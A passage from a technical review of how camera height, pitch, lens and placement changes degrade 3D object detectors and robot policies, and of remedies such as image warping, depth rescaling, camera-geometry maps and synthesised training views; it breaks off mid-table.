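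Their remedy is to average the two distances inside the network. In the example, the mean of 25 m and 36 m is 30.5 m. If the height changes by a ratio r, one estimate is wrong by a factor of 1/r and the other by a factor of r, but their average has a relative error of only about (r − 1)²/2. Real detectors follow neither rule exactly, but averaging brought GUP Net's mean distance error close to zero at both extreme heights. Individual errors can still be large, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. Average precision rose to 19.5 per cent at the lowest position and 27.3 per cent at the highest, still less than half of what the oracles achieved.

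Kumar and colleagues also let the network learn how to weight the two estimates. At the training height, the learned weights did slightly better than a plain average, 56.5 against 55.7 per cent. At the extreme heights they did worse, 8.3 against 9.5 per cent. The training data came from a single height, so training could not favour weights that work at other heights. The plain average generalised better because the researchers had fixed its weights in advance.

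The evidence that the remedy works outside simulation is weak. GUP Net was trained on nuScenes, with the camera 1.51 m above the ground, and tested on a robot dataset with the camera at 0.75 m. Averaging raised its score for cars from 0.02 to 0.30 per cent at a more lenient overlap threshold, compared with 28.6 per cent for an oracle.

### Giving the network the extrinsics

Giving the network the camera's position as an additional input does not solve the identifiability problem if that position never changes during training. Suppose a layer computes W c + b, where c is the list of camera parameters and W and b are learned weights. If c always equals c₀, only the sum W c₀ + b affects the training error. W could be zero, so that the network ignores the camera, or it could be large, so that a new position would change the output in some arbitrary way.

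Experiments have produced both outcomes. In the CARLA experiments described earlier, Cross View Transformers (CVT) did not use the camera extrinsics, so Klinghoffer and colleagues attribute its drop in performance entirely to unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues saw little benefit from adding an encoding of the camera's rays to GUP Net. At the highest camera position, it scored 10.1 per cent with the encoding and 7.2 per cent without it.

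In a second experiment, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained CVT on 30,000 images from 43 real drives. Calibration errors made the recorded extrinsics vary slightly, and this time the network learned to use them. They then tested it on simulated images from changed camera positions, once with the true extrinsics and once with the extrinsics from training. They scored its predictions by intersection over union (IoU).

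| Change of camera | True extrinsics | Training extrinsics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 1.5 m along the viewing direction | 0.017 | 0.156 |
| 0.2 m higher | 0.094 | 0.175 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.003 | 0.170 |

The network did better with the wrong extrinsics than with the correct ones in every changed camera position. It had learned how to respond to extrinsics from tiny variations and had to extrapolate far beyond them. If the recorded heights varied by a centimetre, for instance, a rise of 0.8 m would be 80 times that variation.

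Both columns use the same images, so the gap between them comes from the parameter values. At +0.8 m, that gap is the whole measured loss. At −10° of pitch, the score dropped from 0.170 to 0.078 even with familiar values, and using the true values lowered it by another 0.064. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to cause much of the loss for pitch but almost none for height.

That division is only approximate. The training extrinsics are wrong for the new images, so some of the drop to 0.078 may come from this mismatch rather than from the unfamiliar images. A test on the original images with altered extrinsics would isolate the effect of the parameters, but Klinghoffer and colleagues do not report one. The unchanged score at +0.8 m also doesn't show how well a network could do at that height, since one trained partly on synthetic images from there reached 0.214. In the CARLA experiment, CVT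 lost much of its accuracy when the camera rose, even though it ignored the extrinsics. The network trained on real drives did poorly on simulated images even before the camera moved, and its maps may have been too coarse to show the same error.

Another result supports the conclusion about parameter values. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained CVT again, randomly rotating the extrinsics and object labels together but leaving the images unchanged. With the true extrinsics, the score rose from 0.003 to 0.132 at +0.8 m and from 0.014 to 0.126 at −10° of pitch. Training had now included varied camera parameters, and new values lowered the score less. At +5° of pitch, however, the score was only 0.028.

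Robot arms have a similar problem. A policy that outputs movements in the robot's coordinates needs the transformation between camera and robot (the camera extrinsics), which Li and colleagues describe as a hidden variable that the policy has to memorise. Varying the camera in training does not necessarily force the policy to learn this geometry. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on six simulated tasks, each with a fixed and a randomised background. Policies without extrinsics often inferred the camera's position from the static background, a shortcut that failed when the workspace or camera moved. Supplying the extrinsics improved performance from new viewpoints in these tasks.

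### Underspecification

The general name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently in use. Testing on more held-out images from the same camera cannot reveal the difference, because the models agree on those images too.

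Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net three times with different random seeds. The runs scored 56.0, 53.8 and 52.9 per cent at the training height, and 7.5, 7.2 and 10.8 per cent with the camera 0.76 m higher. The run that did worst at the original height did best at the new one, so an engineer who chose by ordinary test score would have discarded it, though all three scores fell sharply. A network that handles other heights could fit the same training data, but these runs gave no sign that this training procedure would find one by chance.

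### Do larger models learn the geometry anyway?

Most of these networks are small and were trained on narrow data. The identifiability argument applies less strictly to a model trained on millions of images from thousands of cameras, because it could learn from them how pictures change with viewpoint. DPT's better handling of pitch is some evidence for this.

Large robot policies give the objection limited support. They start from models trained on internet images, but *AnyCamVLA* (2026) notes that they tend to overfit to their training viewpoints, and attributes this to a lack of explicit spatial supervision and camera information. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) acknowledges that the weakness persists after training on millions of demonstrations. It attributes the weakness to the part of the model that represents space, and reports that adapting this part recovers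 much of the lost performance. Some policies, such as HiMem-WAM in the camera test described earlier, also handle camera changes well without adaptation.

*Homeward* (2026) measures how much of a policy's failure comes from the unfamiliar viewpoint. The researchers used true depth and camera positions from the simulator to redraw each image from the training viewpoint, then passed it to an unchanged OpenVLA-OFT. On one group of LIBERO tasks, success under the severest camera shifts rose from 35.5 to 82.9 per cent. The policy could still do most of the tasks when it received the old view, but it had not learned in pretraining to convert new views to that one. A real robot lacks the exact information used for the redrawing. When the researchers used standard 3D reconstruction models instead, the result was sometimes worse than no correction, because the moving arm came out distorted.

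Metric depth models, which estimate the distance in metres to every pixel of a single image, are a better test of the objection because many of them train on images from a wide range of cameras. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) evaluates such models on 4,406 images from seven benchmarks and counts an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels have roughly the right depth. Depth Pro, which estimates the camera's field of view itself, failed on 44.0 per cent of images. Multiplying each depth map by the single factor that fitted best reduced the failures to 0.4 per cent. The model had learned the shape of scenes very well but often got their scale wrong, which a single image does not determine. Supplying the true intrinsics reduced the failures only to 31.4 per cent, so an unknown focal length explains less than a third of them.

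Some of these models also seem to judge distance by apparent size, a different cue from the one the 2019 networks used. Enlarging the middle of a photograph has exactly the same effect as a longer focal length and does not change the distances in the scene. *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) finds that metric depth models mistake the enlargement for a camera that has moved closer, as they would if they relied on size. Relying on size makes a model less sensitive to camera height, but distance judged by either size or the row is proportional to the focal length, so a model that misjudges the focal length still gets the scale wrong.

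Broad training also covers a limited range of camera positions. *AerialMetric* (2026) tested two large depth models, MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2, on drone images. Their accuracy fell sharply as altitude increased from 80 m to 120 m, and they failed badly at some camera pitches, including straight down. These heights are far above those a car or robot arm needs. A version of MoGe-2 trained further on aerial images stayed accurate across all the altitudes and pitches tested, which suggests the original model lacked suitable examples rather than the capacity to learn from them.

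## Can the camera's geometry be built into the model?

Much of how an image changes when a camera moves is geometry, which a network does not have to learn from data. Engineers normally calibrate the cameras on a car, so they know the intrinsics and extrinsics and can write the projection equations into the model. Some published designs use this geometry to change the input images, and others use it inside the network to change how it handles features and depth. A recent design for robot arms applies it at the output. Accuracy on a new rig depends mostly on what each design still leaves for the network to learn or the designer to assume.

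### Warping every image to a standard camera

A network doesn't need to handle changes in camera position if its images always come from the same position. Designers can approximate this by converting every real image, both in training and on any later vehicle, into the one that a fixed virtual camera would have taken.

If the virtual camera has the same centre as the real one, the conversion is exact. It uses the homography for a turning camera, K R K⁻¹, with the virtual camera's intrinsics K′ replacing the first K to give K′ R K⁻¹. The only losses are parts of the view the real camera did not cover and detail that disappears when a long-focus image is shrunk.

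If the centres differ, the conversion needs the depth of every pixel. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniDrive*, supply it by assumption. For each pixel (u, v) of the virtual image, they first suppose that it shows the road. With the virtual camera at height h, the point would then be at depth

Z = f h / (v − v₀)

and at a sideways distance of (u − u₀) Z / f. If the point is closer to the camera than a set limit D₀, they keep it. If not, they place it at distance D₀ along the pixel's ray. They describe this far surface as similar to a cylinder, although the formula keeps every far point equally distant from the camera's centre, which makes the surface a sphere. Rays above the horizon never reach the road, so they need the far surface too. The extrinsics and intrinsics then give the pixel at which the real camera would see the assumed point, and the method copies its colour into the virtual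 image. Where several real cameras cover the point, it blends their colours.

This works for the road but not for most objects standing on it. Suppose the virtual camera is 1.5 m above the road, the real one is 0.3 m directly above it, both are level with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and D₀ is 50 m. A car 1.5 m tall stands 20 m away. Its tyres touch the road 90 rows below the horizon in the real image, and the warp correctly moves them to row 75. The roof should move to the horizon, because it is as high as the virtual camera, but the warp treats the roof's pixel as a point 50 m away and moves it to row 9. The car is then 66 rows tall instead of 75, or 12 per cent too short. A network that estimated distance from the contact point would still get 20 m, but one that relied on size would get about 23 m.

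Kuang and colleagues object to such warps for this reason, arguing that assuming a spherical or cylindrical scene destroys its 3D structure and that resizing and cropping lose resolution and texture. The distortion grows with the distance between the real and virtual cameras, so UniDrive optimises the virtual rig to limit it. To measure the error, it takes each corner of the labelled 3D boxes, finds the angle between where the warp puts the corner and where a camera at the virtual position would have recorded it, and multiplies that angle by the corner's distance. An evolutionary search then tries many virtual rigs, repeatedly sampling new ones around the best, to minimise the total error over all the rigs that will share the detector. The design therefore uses the target rigs' geometry, but none of their images. A simpler virtual rig, with every camera at the centre of the roof, also helped,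 but it worked well for some real rigs and poorly for others.

Li and colleagues tested UniDrive in CARLA with eight rigs on the same routes, using the camera-only version of BEVFusion. The table gives mAP for a detector trained on one rig of six cameras, each with an 80° field of view.

| Test rig | Unmodified | With UniDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Training rig (six cameras, 80°) | 0.667 | 0.694 |
| Same lenses, different placement | 0.633 | 0.662 |
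| Five cameras, 75° | 0.304 | 0.652 |
| Six cameras, 70° | 0.164 | 0.689 |
| Five cameras, 70°, and one of 110° | 0.092 | 0.637 |
| Four cameras, 95° | 0.038 | 0.559 |
| Six cameras, 60° | 0.018 | 0.596 |
| Eight cameras, 50° | 0.004 | 0.612 |

The improvement is very large, but nearly all of it comes from rigs with different lenses. The warp can correct for a lens without assuming anything about depth. When only the placement changed, the unmodified detector lost only 0.034, and UniDrive improved its score on the new rig by 0.029. When the detector moved from the second placement to the first, the improvement was 0.013. UniDrive also lowered the score of a detector trained and tested on the second rig, from 0.691 to 0.631.

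In a separate test of camera height, Li and colleagues trained the detector with cameras at 1.6 m and ran it with them at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 m. They reported a performance loss of more than 10 per cent without UniDrive and 3.0 per cent with it, which is a good result for a shift of up to 0.9 m. This may be because the warp correctly places the point where an object meets the road, which van Dijk and de Croon found to be the dominant cue in their depth networks. All of these tests took place in simulation, and the ground assumption should do worse on hills and crests, where the road departs from the plane under the car.

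### Lifting image features into the ego frame

The warp assigns each pixel a depth before the network processes the image. Lift, Splat, Shoot (Philion and Fidler, 2020) has the network estimate depth instead. The BEV detectors in many of the tests described earlier derive from this method.

The "lift" step runs on each image separately. Every pixel gets a fixed list of candidate depths, from 4 m to 45 m at intervals of 1 m. The network outputs a vector **c** that describes what the pixel shows, and a set of weights α that add up to 1 over the candidate depths. The feature at depth d is

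**c**_d = α_d **c**.

The network puts nearly all of **c** at one point on the ray when it predicts the depth with high confidence, and spreads **c** along the ray when its confidence is low. The intrinsics and extrinsics determine where each of these points lies in the ego frame, with no learned parameters. In the "splat" step, the model divides the ground into cells of 0.5 m by 0.5 m, out to 50 m on each side of the car, and adds up the features above each cell. A second network takes the resulting map as input.

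The sum does not depend on the order of the cameras, and moving the ego frame moves all the features with it, so the model keeps those two symmetries by design. Philion and Fidler show the value of these symmetries by comparing the model with an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size that received the same images but no camera geometry. They trained both on nuScenes and tested them on Lyft. For cars, the ordinary network scored an IoU of 0.070, and Lift, Splat, Shoot scored 0.214. When trained on Lyft itself, they scored 0.307 and 0.431. After the change of dataset, the model with the built-in projection therefore reached about half of its Lyft-trained score, while the ordinary network reached less than a quarter.

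In another test, they trained the model on four of the six nuScenes cameras. Adding the other two at test time raised the IoU from 0.265 to 0.279. The model could therefore use images from cameras it had never trained on, although those cameras were on the same cars and differed mainly in the direction they faced.

Lift, Splat, Shoot loses the other half of its score on Lyft because the weights α come from the image. If the weights follow the fixed road rule, which placed a car at 25 m instead of 30 m when the camera rose by 0.3 m, the model will project the car's features exactly, but to a depth of 25 m, ten cells from where they belong.

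Better depth labels do not solve this. BEVDepth follows the same plan and adds LiDAR measurements as training targets for depth, yet it almost completely failed when transferred directly from nuScenes to Waymo. It had learned the correct depths for nuScenes images from the LiDAR. BEVFormer works in the other direction: it starts from map cells and looks up the image features where each cell projects. It needs no explicit depth, but its network still has to learn which features there indicate a car at that distance, and it also failed on Waymo.

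### Predicting depth for a standard focal length

Designers can remove one part of the depth error with arithmetic, because distance estimates scale with the focal length. That scaling made a car 20 m away look like one 31 m away when the 14-rig benchmark shortened the focal length from 1,000 pixels to 640.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, made use of this in a method with the name DG-BEV. Their network predicts a scaled depth

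d = (s / c) Z, with s = √(1/f_x² + 1/f_y²),

where Z is the true depth, f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths, and c is the value of s at a reference focal length. With square pixels, this is just d = Z f_ref / f. To recover the true depth, the model multiplies d by f / f_ref. In the example, with a reference of 1,000 pixels, the network outputs the 31 m that the picture suggests, and multiplying by 0.64 gives 20 m. During training, DG-BEV also resizes the images at random, which has the same effect as changing the focal length.

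The rescaling is exact for a change of focal length, apart from resolution, but it doesn't correct for the camera's height or pitch. To address these, Wang and colleagues simulate other camera orientations during training. They pick a random change of yaw, pitch and roll, calculate where five points on the base of each labelled box would appear before and after the change, fit a homography to those pairs and warp the image with it. Because the fit uses only points on the bases of objects, the warp is more accurate for the road than for the objects standing on it. To keep the network's features from encoding the focal length, they also train a small classifier to identify it from those features, and train the main network to make the classifier fail.

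In the comparison by Kuang and colleagues, DG-BEV raised BEVDepth's mAP from 0.040 to 0.297 when the detector was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo. The average position error of the cars it found fell from 1.30 m to 0.82 m. Kuang and colleagues' own method, which came three years after DG-BEV, reached an mAP of 0.381, so DG-BEV accounts for most of the improvement on this transfer. DG-BEV's rescaling works only in detectors that predict depth explicitly, so it can't be used in PETR or BEVFormer.

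### Describing the camera pixel by pixel

*CoIn3D* applies to all of these detectors because it changes the image features. It calculates nine numbers for every pixel from the intrinsics and extrinsics and arranges them in four maps.

The inverse focal map has the same value everywhere in an image,

M_IF = 1 / f².

An object's area in the image is proportional to f², so a car at a given distance covers 2.4 times as many pixels at a focal length of 1,000 as at 640. A detector that adds up features over the car's pixels would get a total 2.4 times as large. Multiplying the features by M_IF removes this difference. The area rule is exact, but the useful signal grows in proportion to area only under an assumption about how the network uses its features.

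The ground depth map gives the depth each pixel would have if it showed a flat road. Kuang and colleagues take points on the road in the ego frame, transform them to the camera's coordinates and fit a plane AX + BY + CZ + D = 0. For pixel (u, v), the depth is

M_GD(u, v) = −D / (A (u − u₀)/f + B (v − v₀)/f + C).

For a level camera at height H, this reduces to f H / (v − v₀). The map provides the height correction that a network trained at one height lacks. In the earlier example of the car at 30 m, the map's value at the tyre's pixel is 30 m whether the camera is 1.5 m or 1.8 m high.

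The ground gradient map describes how fast the road recedes from one row to the next,

M_GG = log(1 / (M_GD(u, v) − M_GD(u, v + 1)) + 1).

At a distance of 30 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one image row covers about 0.6 m of road for a camera 1.5 m high and 0.5 m for a camera 1.8 m high. The logarithm only brings the values into a range that suits training. The network could work out everything in this map from the ground depth map, and Kuang and colleagues describe the whole set as over-complete.

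The last map holds the Plücker coordinates of each pixel's ray, a standard way to write down a line in space. For the pixel p = (u, v, 1), they are

d = R K⁻¹ p,  m = t × d,

where R and t are the rotation and position of the camera in the ego frame. The vector d is the direction of the ray. The moment m, a cross product, locates the ray in space: any other point on the ray has the form t + s d, and (t + s d) × d is again t × d. Turning the camera changes both vectors, whereas moving it without turning changes only m. If a camera faces straight ahead from a point directly above the origin of the ego frame, the moment of its central ray has a length equal to the camera's height.

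The network multiplies its image features by M_IF, passes the other three maps through a small learned layer, and adds the result to the features. It also receives all four maps unprocessed. The maps are exact on any rig if the calibration is correct and the road is flat, but the network has to learn how to use them.

### Why the maps need varied views

Kuang and colleagues also train on synthesised views. They use LiDAR recordings and labelled boxes to build surface models of the background and each object, then calculate the depth of every pixel from those models. With these depths, they convert the camera images into a cloud of coloured points. Points from other moments of the drive fill in some surfaces that the cameras could not see at the time. Each point becomes a small opaque ball of fixed size, in a format that lets graphics hardware draw about 450 images a second. During training,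 the program picks random camera rigs and draws the scene for them. The new views show parallax, which no warp of a single image can provide. The method needs LiDAR only for the training data.

The score in the ablation, NDS*, combines detection precision with errors in position, size and heading:

NDS* = [3 mAP + (1 − position error) + (1 − size error) + (1 − heading error)] / 6.

Position errors are in metres and heading errors in radians, and any error above 1 counts as 1. All the detectors below are versions of BEVDepth tested on Waymo. The oracle was trained on Waymo and the others on nuScenes.

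| Camera information | Training images | mAP | NDS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth's own module | Real | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| None | Real and synthesised | 0.041 | 0.224 |
| BEVDepth's own module | Real and synthesised | 0.190 | 0.347 |
| Four maps | Real | 0.215 | 0.358 |
| Four maps | Real and synthesised | 0.381 | 0.513 |
| Oracle | Waymo | 0.552 | 0.649 |

The unmodified detector's score of 0.178 overstates how well it worked. Nearly all of the score comes from estimating the size and heading of the few cars it found, and detection precision contributes only 0.02.

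Without the camera information, adding synthesised views hardly changed mAP. NDS* rose from 0.178 to 0.224, but the gain came from better heading estimates. This fits the geometry, since the same row of pixels corresponds to different distances at different camera heights. A network trained on many cameras that it can't tell apart can do little better than learn a compromise between them. Even BEVDepth's existing simple module, which feeds the camera parameters to the network as a list of numbers, raised mAP from 0.041 to 0.190 once the training views varied.

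The maps have the opposite weakness if the detector trains only on real images. The cameras on nuScenes cars point in different directions, and the rear one has a wider lens, but their heights barely vary, so training teaches the network little about how depth changes with height. The maps alone still doubled NDS*, to 0.358. One likely reason is that the division by f² is fixed arithmetic and works without varied examples. CAM-Convs, an older method that gives the network maps of the intrinsics but relies on training to learn how to use them, scored only 0.185 on this transfer.

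Together, the maps and synthesised views gained 0.335 over the unmodified detector, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.180 and 0.046. The views provide examples from many cameras, and the maps give the network information about the camera that produced each one.

When Kuang and colleagues added the maps one at a time, with the synthesised views in place, the inverse focal map gave the largest gain, raising NDS* from 0.224 to 0.462. Ground depth then raised it to 0.498, the ground gradient to 0.506 and the rays to 0.513. The ground depth map also reduced the average position error from 0.81 m to 0.70 m. The last two gains in NDS* are small and could be chance, since the paper reports only one score for each version. The order also matters, because the rays already contain the focal length and the camera's height and might have raised the score more if they had been added first.

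Part of the remedy does address the camera's position, although focal length accounts for the largest step in the improvement. With the maps in place, randomly resizing the real images, which mimics a change of lens, raised NDS* from 0.358 to 0.418 but increased the average position error from 0.89 m to 0.99 m. Adding the synthesised views reduced the error to 0.69 m and raised NDS* to 0.513.

The full method also helped the other detectors. On the same transfer, NDS* rose from 0.069 to 0.379 for BEVFormer and from 0.066 to 0.309 for PETR. *CoIn3D*'s lead over rival methods varies with the direction of transfer. From nuScenes to Waymo, it scored 0.513, while UDGA-BEV, a 2024 method that also requires overlapping cameras to agree on depth, scored 0.459. From Waymo to nuScenes, *CoIn3D* scored 0.481 and UDGA-BEV scored 0.477.

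### Robot movements in camera coordinates

Robot policies usually have no explicit depth to correct, since they output movements. CamVLA, the remedy that Li and colleagues added to π0 and GR00T N1.7 in July 2026, separates the movement from the camera's position at the output. The network predicts how the gripper should move in the camera's own coordinates, where "left" means left in the picture. In parallel, a small additional network estimates the transformation from the camera to the robot's base, consisting of a rotation R and a translation τ. The model combines the two with

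Δp_base = R Δp_cam,  Δr_base = R Δr_cam,

where Δp is the change in the gripper's position and Δr the change in its orientation.

The translation τ does not appear. A point p in camera coordinates is at R p + τ in the robot's coordinates, so τ cancels when the model subtracts the start of a movement from its end. An error in the estimated distance between camera and base therefore has no effect on the movement. The policy is still not invariant to a translation of the camera, because the translation changes the image through parallax and the network must predict the right movement from the new image.

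A simulation separates these two difficulties. Li and colleagues trained on views spaced evenly along a half circle around the robot, then tested on views between them. They also ran CamVLA with the true transformation in place of its own estimate. The table gives success rates averaged over six tasks.

| Interval between training views | π0 | CamVLA | CamVLA, true transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
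| 15° | 33.2% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 30° | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |

Even with the true transformation, which makes the conversion to the robot's coordinates exact, success fell by half as the training views became sparser. Li and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images cause most of the decline. Some of the decline may come from having less data, because each view contributed 100 demonstrations per task and the number of views fell from 13 to 5.

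The rotation estimate also depends on the training views. In the tests on a real arm, its average error was 2.5° with the cameras in their original positions and 4.7° after a 5° shift, nearly as large as the shift itself. After a 15° shift, the error was 9.4°, enough to put a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off course. The policy can correct some of this as it receives new images. When Li and colleagues added random rotation errors of 5° in simulation, success fell only from 64.0 to 58.7 per cent. But they drew a new error at each planning step, so the errors could partly cancel. An error that is always in the same direction, as a misjudged real camera might produce, could do more harm.

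Li and colleagues also found that the choice of features affects how smoothly the estimated camera position changes as the camera moves. Features from deep inside the language model gave a slightly higher success rate, 53.5 per cent, but the estimated position jumped at angles between the training views. They chose features from the image encoder instead because they considered such jumps a risk on a physical robot.

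### Calibrated views for robots

*VersaCamVLA*, published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach and requires the position of every camera. It cuts each image into patches and attaches the Plücker coordinates of the rays to the colours. A transformer then condenses the patches from any number of cameras into a fixed set of 3,072 vectors called scene tokens.

To make these tokens describe the scene rather than the pictures, the researchers first train the network to predict views. Given the tokens and the rays of a target camera, a second network must produce that camera's image, the outlines in it and a map of which objects are where. The training data come from several fixed cameras and from the cameras on the robot's wrists, which move through many positions as the arms work. After this training, the researchers discard the second network, freeze the first, compress the tokens to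 192 and give them to π0.5 alongside its normal images.

They tested the policy with four views on 16 simulated two-armed tasks. For each attempt, they moved each camera by up to 90° around the workspace, changed its distance by up to 20 per cent, set its pitch between 25° and 75°, and re-aimed it at the centre of the workspace. Average success was 53.4 per cent at the training positions and 52.6 per cent at the new ones, while the success rate of π0.5 alone fell from 48.9 to 32.9 per cent. Larger shifts did not reduce the policy's success, which was 53.4 per cent in a separate test with shifts of 60° to 90°.

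Some individual tasks changed more than the average. Success at placing an empty cup fell from 85 to 72 per cent, and success at stacking three blocks fell from 51 to 43 per cent, while several other tasks improved. With 100 attempts per task, some of these differences will be due to chance. On a real robot, success rose from 53.3 to 58.3 per cent when the cameras moved, but three more successes in 60 attempts are too few to show an improvement. π0.5's success rate fell from 41.7 to 13.3 per cent, and the gap between the two models is too large to dismiss.

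Of these designs, this one comes closest to invariance in its published tests, but almost all of that robustness is learned. Only the ray coordinates are exact. The network had to learn from examples how to combine them with the colours, and it started from a model already trained to predict new views of general scenes. Without the varied sampling of wrist and fixed cameras, success at new positions was about four points lower, at 48.8 per cent. Every test camera faced the workspace, so the results do not cover a camera that a collision has knocked to the side.

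### What each design needs at deployment

| Design | Exact on a new rig | Assumed or learned | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp to a virtual camera | Change of direction and focal length | Depth, from an assumed road and far surface | Intrinsics, extrinsics, camera height |
| Lifted features | Position of a feature at a given depth | Depth | Intrinsics, extrinsics |
| Standard focal length | Scaling of depth with focal length | Depth at the reference focal length | Intrinsics; extrinsics for the BEV map |
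| Four camera maps | The maps, on a flat road | How to use them | Intrinsics, extrinsics, position of the road plane |
| Movements in camera coordinates | Conversion to robot coordinates, for a correct rotation | The movement and the rotation | One image |
| Scene tokens | Rays | The scene description and the movement | Intrinsics and extrinsics of every view |

All but one of these designs depend on calibration, so errors in the supplied extrinsics become a new source of failure. Scene tokens seem fairly tolerant of such errors. In simulation, errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm and 5° along each axis reduced success by only about two points. CamVLA does not need extrinsics, but its estimate of the camera's rotation gets worse when the camera leaves the familiar range.

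### Why rotation can be built in and translation cannot

A designer can build a symmetry into a network if a rule turns the input before a change into the input after it. Such a rule exists for reordering the cameras and for choosing a different ego frame. Philion and Fidler's model has both symmetries, whatever weights it learns.

Camera rotation and changes in focal length follow such rules too, so a model can build in both by warping its images. An ordinary convolutional network lacks the rotation symmetry because rotating the camera stretches the image as well as shifting it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a 65° field of view, a 1° turn moves the edge of the image by about 25 pixels and the middle by about 17.

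When the camera translates, no rule can compute the new image from the original image alone. A large photograph of a street, placed in front of the camera, can produce the same image as the street itself. If the camera then moves 30 cm to the side, the two images differ because only the street has parallax. A rule that uses only the original image would give the same result for both, so it would be wrong for at least one of them, whatever the network's architecture.

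Two calibrated cameras that see the same object can supply the missing depth by triangulation. But the camera views on the nuScenes and Lyft cars overlap only slightly, so most objects appear in only one image at a time. For those objects, a system without LiDAR has to rely on an assumption about the road or on what the network learned about how roads and cars look from the camera position used in training.

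## Does training on many camera positions produce invariance?

Training on many camera positions shows a network how its images change when the camera moves. In published tests, this often recovers more than half of the accuracy lost when the camera position changes, but the effect at positions outside the training data ranges from a large gain to a loss.

### Sources of varied views

Real cars with different rigs give the most faithful images, but they are expensive because the cameras must be fitted, the cars driven and the recordings labelled again for each rig. Klinghoffer and colleagues note that companies collect data from many places and situations but, because of cost, from only a few rigs. Separate drives also differ in traffic, weather and streets, so the training data never shows the same moment from two rigs.

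In some fleets, camera positions vary whether or not the operators want them to. Piñeiro Monteagudo (2026), in *Label-Efficient Bird’s Eye View Perception from Monocular Cameras*, worked with Verizon Connect, whose customers mount its cameras on their dashboards in positions that vary much more than those in standard research datasets. He built a simulated dataset with many viewpoints and found that a bird's-eye-view (BEV) segmentation network trained on one viewpoint was less accurate on the others. Training on several viewpoints reduced this drop in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

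A simulator can record the same moment from any number of rigs and label it exactly, but its images differ from real ones. Klinghoffer and colleagues tested a network trained on real images and found that, with the camera position unchanged, its IoU was 7.5 percentage points lower on simulated images than on real ones. A network trained in simulation has to handle the reverse change, from simulated to real images, when it drives on real roads.

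Novel-view synthesis uses real, labelled recordings to generate the images that a camera in another position would have taken. It needs no new drives, and labels in the ego frame stay valid because the scene has not changed. But it has to estimate depth, and it has no direct record of surfaces the original camera could not see.

### Synthesised views for a single camera

In 2023, Klinghoffer and colleagues synthesised images from new viewpoints in what they believed was the first study of varied camera viewpoints for 3D driving perception. They adapted Worldsheet, which makes a rough 3D model from one photograph. It stretches a grid of triangles over the scene like a sheet, predicts the depth of each grid point, and colours the sheet with the photograph. A renderer can then draw the sheet from another position. A single sheet cannot represent what is behind a parked car, so the picture distorts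 where depth changes abruptly.

Worldsheet was designed for static scenes, but traffic moves, so the researchers trained it on consecutive frames of real drives. The network redraws the previous and next frames from the position of the current one, and the training loss compares both results with the real current frame. For each pixel, only the smaller of the two errors counts, because a surface hidden in one neighbouring frame is usually visible in the other. The researchers also used LiDAR measurements as training targets for depth. The camera had a 120° lens but the final images covered only 50°, so parts of the scene that entered the frame when the viewpoint moved were generally already in the original picture.

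The researchers then chose six new camera positions and trained a separate Cross View Transformers (CVT) network for each. They kept the number of training images at 30,000 and replaced 25, 50 or 100 per cent of them with synthesised views from the new position. All the tests used simulated images. The best result always came from replacing 25 or 50 per cent. Replacing all the images gave worse results, probably because the network learned from synthesis errors without any original images to balance them.

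With the camera 0.8 m higher, IoU rose from 0.003 to 0.214. At the other five positions it reached between 0.161 and 0.177, close to the 0.170 that the original network scored at its own position. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best of three mixes for each position and do not mention using separate images to choose it.

About four fifths of the recovery at 0.8 m was also available without synthesised images. As described earlier, the original network scored 0.170 there when it received its old extrinsics instead of the true ones. Averaged over the six positions, synthesis gained 0.147 over the network with true extrinsics but only 0.045 over the network with its old ones. The synthesised images helped most with pitch. At −10°, the score was 0.078 with the old extrinsics and 0.165 with synthesis.

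Each of these networks was trained for one known target. To test whether the benefit extends to other pitches, Klinghoffer and colleagues took the networks trained half on the original pitch and half on a new one, and tested them at pitches not used in their training. The average IoU was 0.149 between the two training pitches and 0.148 outside that range. The similar scores are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The test pitches were −10°, −5°, 0° and +5°, so only one combination tests interpolation (training at 0° and −10°, testing at −5°). A change of pitch is also a pure rotation, which involves no parallax.

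Another network trained on more kinds of camera movement. Half of its training images were originals, and one sixth each came from a camera pitched by +5°, moved 1.5 m along the viewing direction, or raised by 0.2 m. It scored 0.206 on the views it had trained on and 0.178 on the others. The three networks built specifically for those other views averaged 0.180. In this experiment, training on a mixture of a few positions worked about as well on unfamiliar positions as training for each of them, but the scores are low and come from only one mixture.

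### Turning an SUV's recordings into a subcompact's

Embacher and colleagues tested image synthesis on a set of six cameras. Their paired SUV and subcompact recordings, described earlier, contain 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes in different simulated towns. They trained six detectors on the SUV's images and tested them on the subcompact's, then repeated the training with images that a neural renderer had converted to the subcompact's camera positions.

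The renderer is a neural radiance field, a network that stores the colour and density of every point in one recorded scene and can draw the scene from any position. The researchers extended NeuRAD, an existing method that models each moving object separately from the background and needs labelled 3D boxes to locate the objects. An alternative that separates moving objects without labels distorted vehicles when the camera moved, because it had fitted the original views too closely. Before drawing new views, the pipeline redraws the original ones and checks them against the recorded images. Training the renderer takes about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for the whole training set.

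The table gives mAP on the subcompact's cameras. The first column is the oracle.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on rendered subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.461 | 0.297 | 0.431 |
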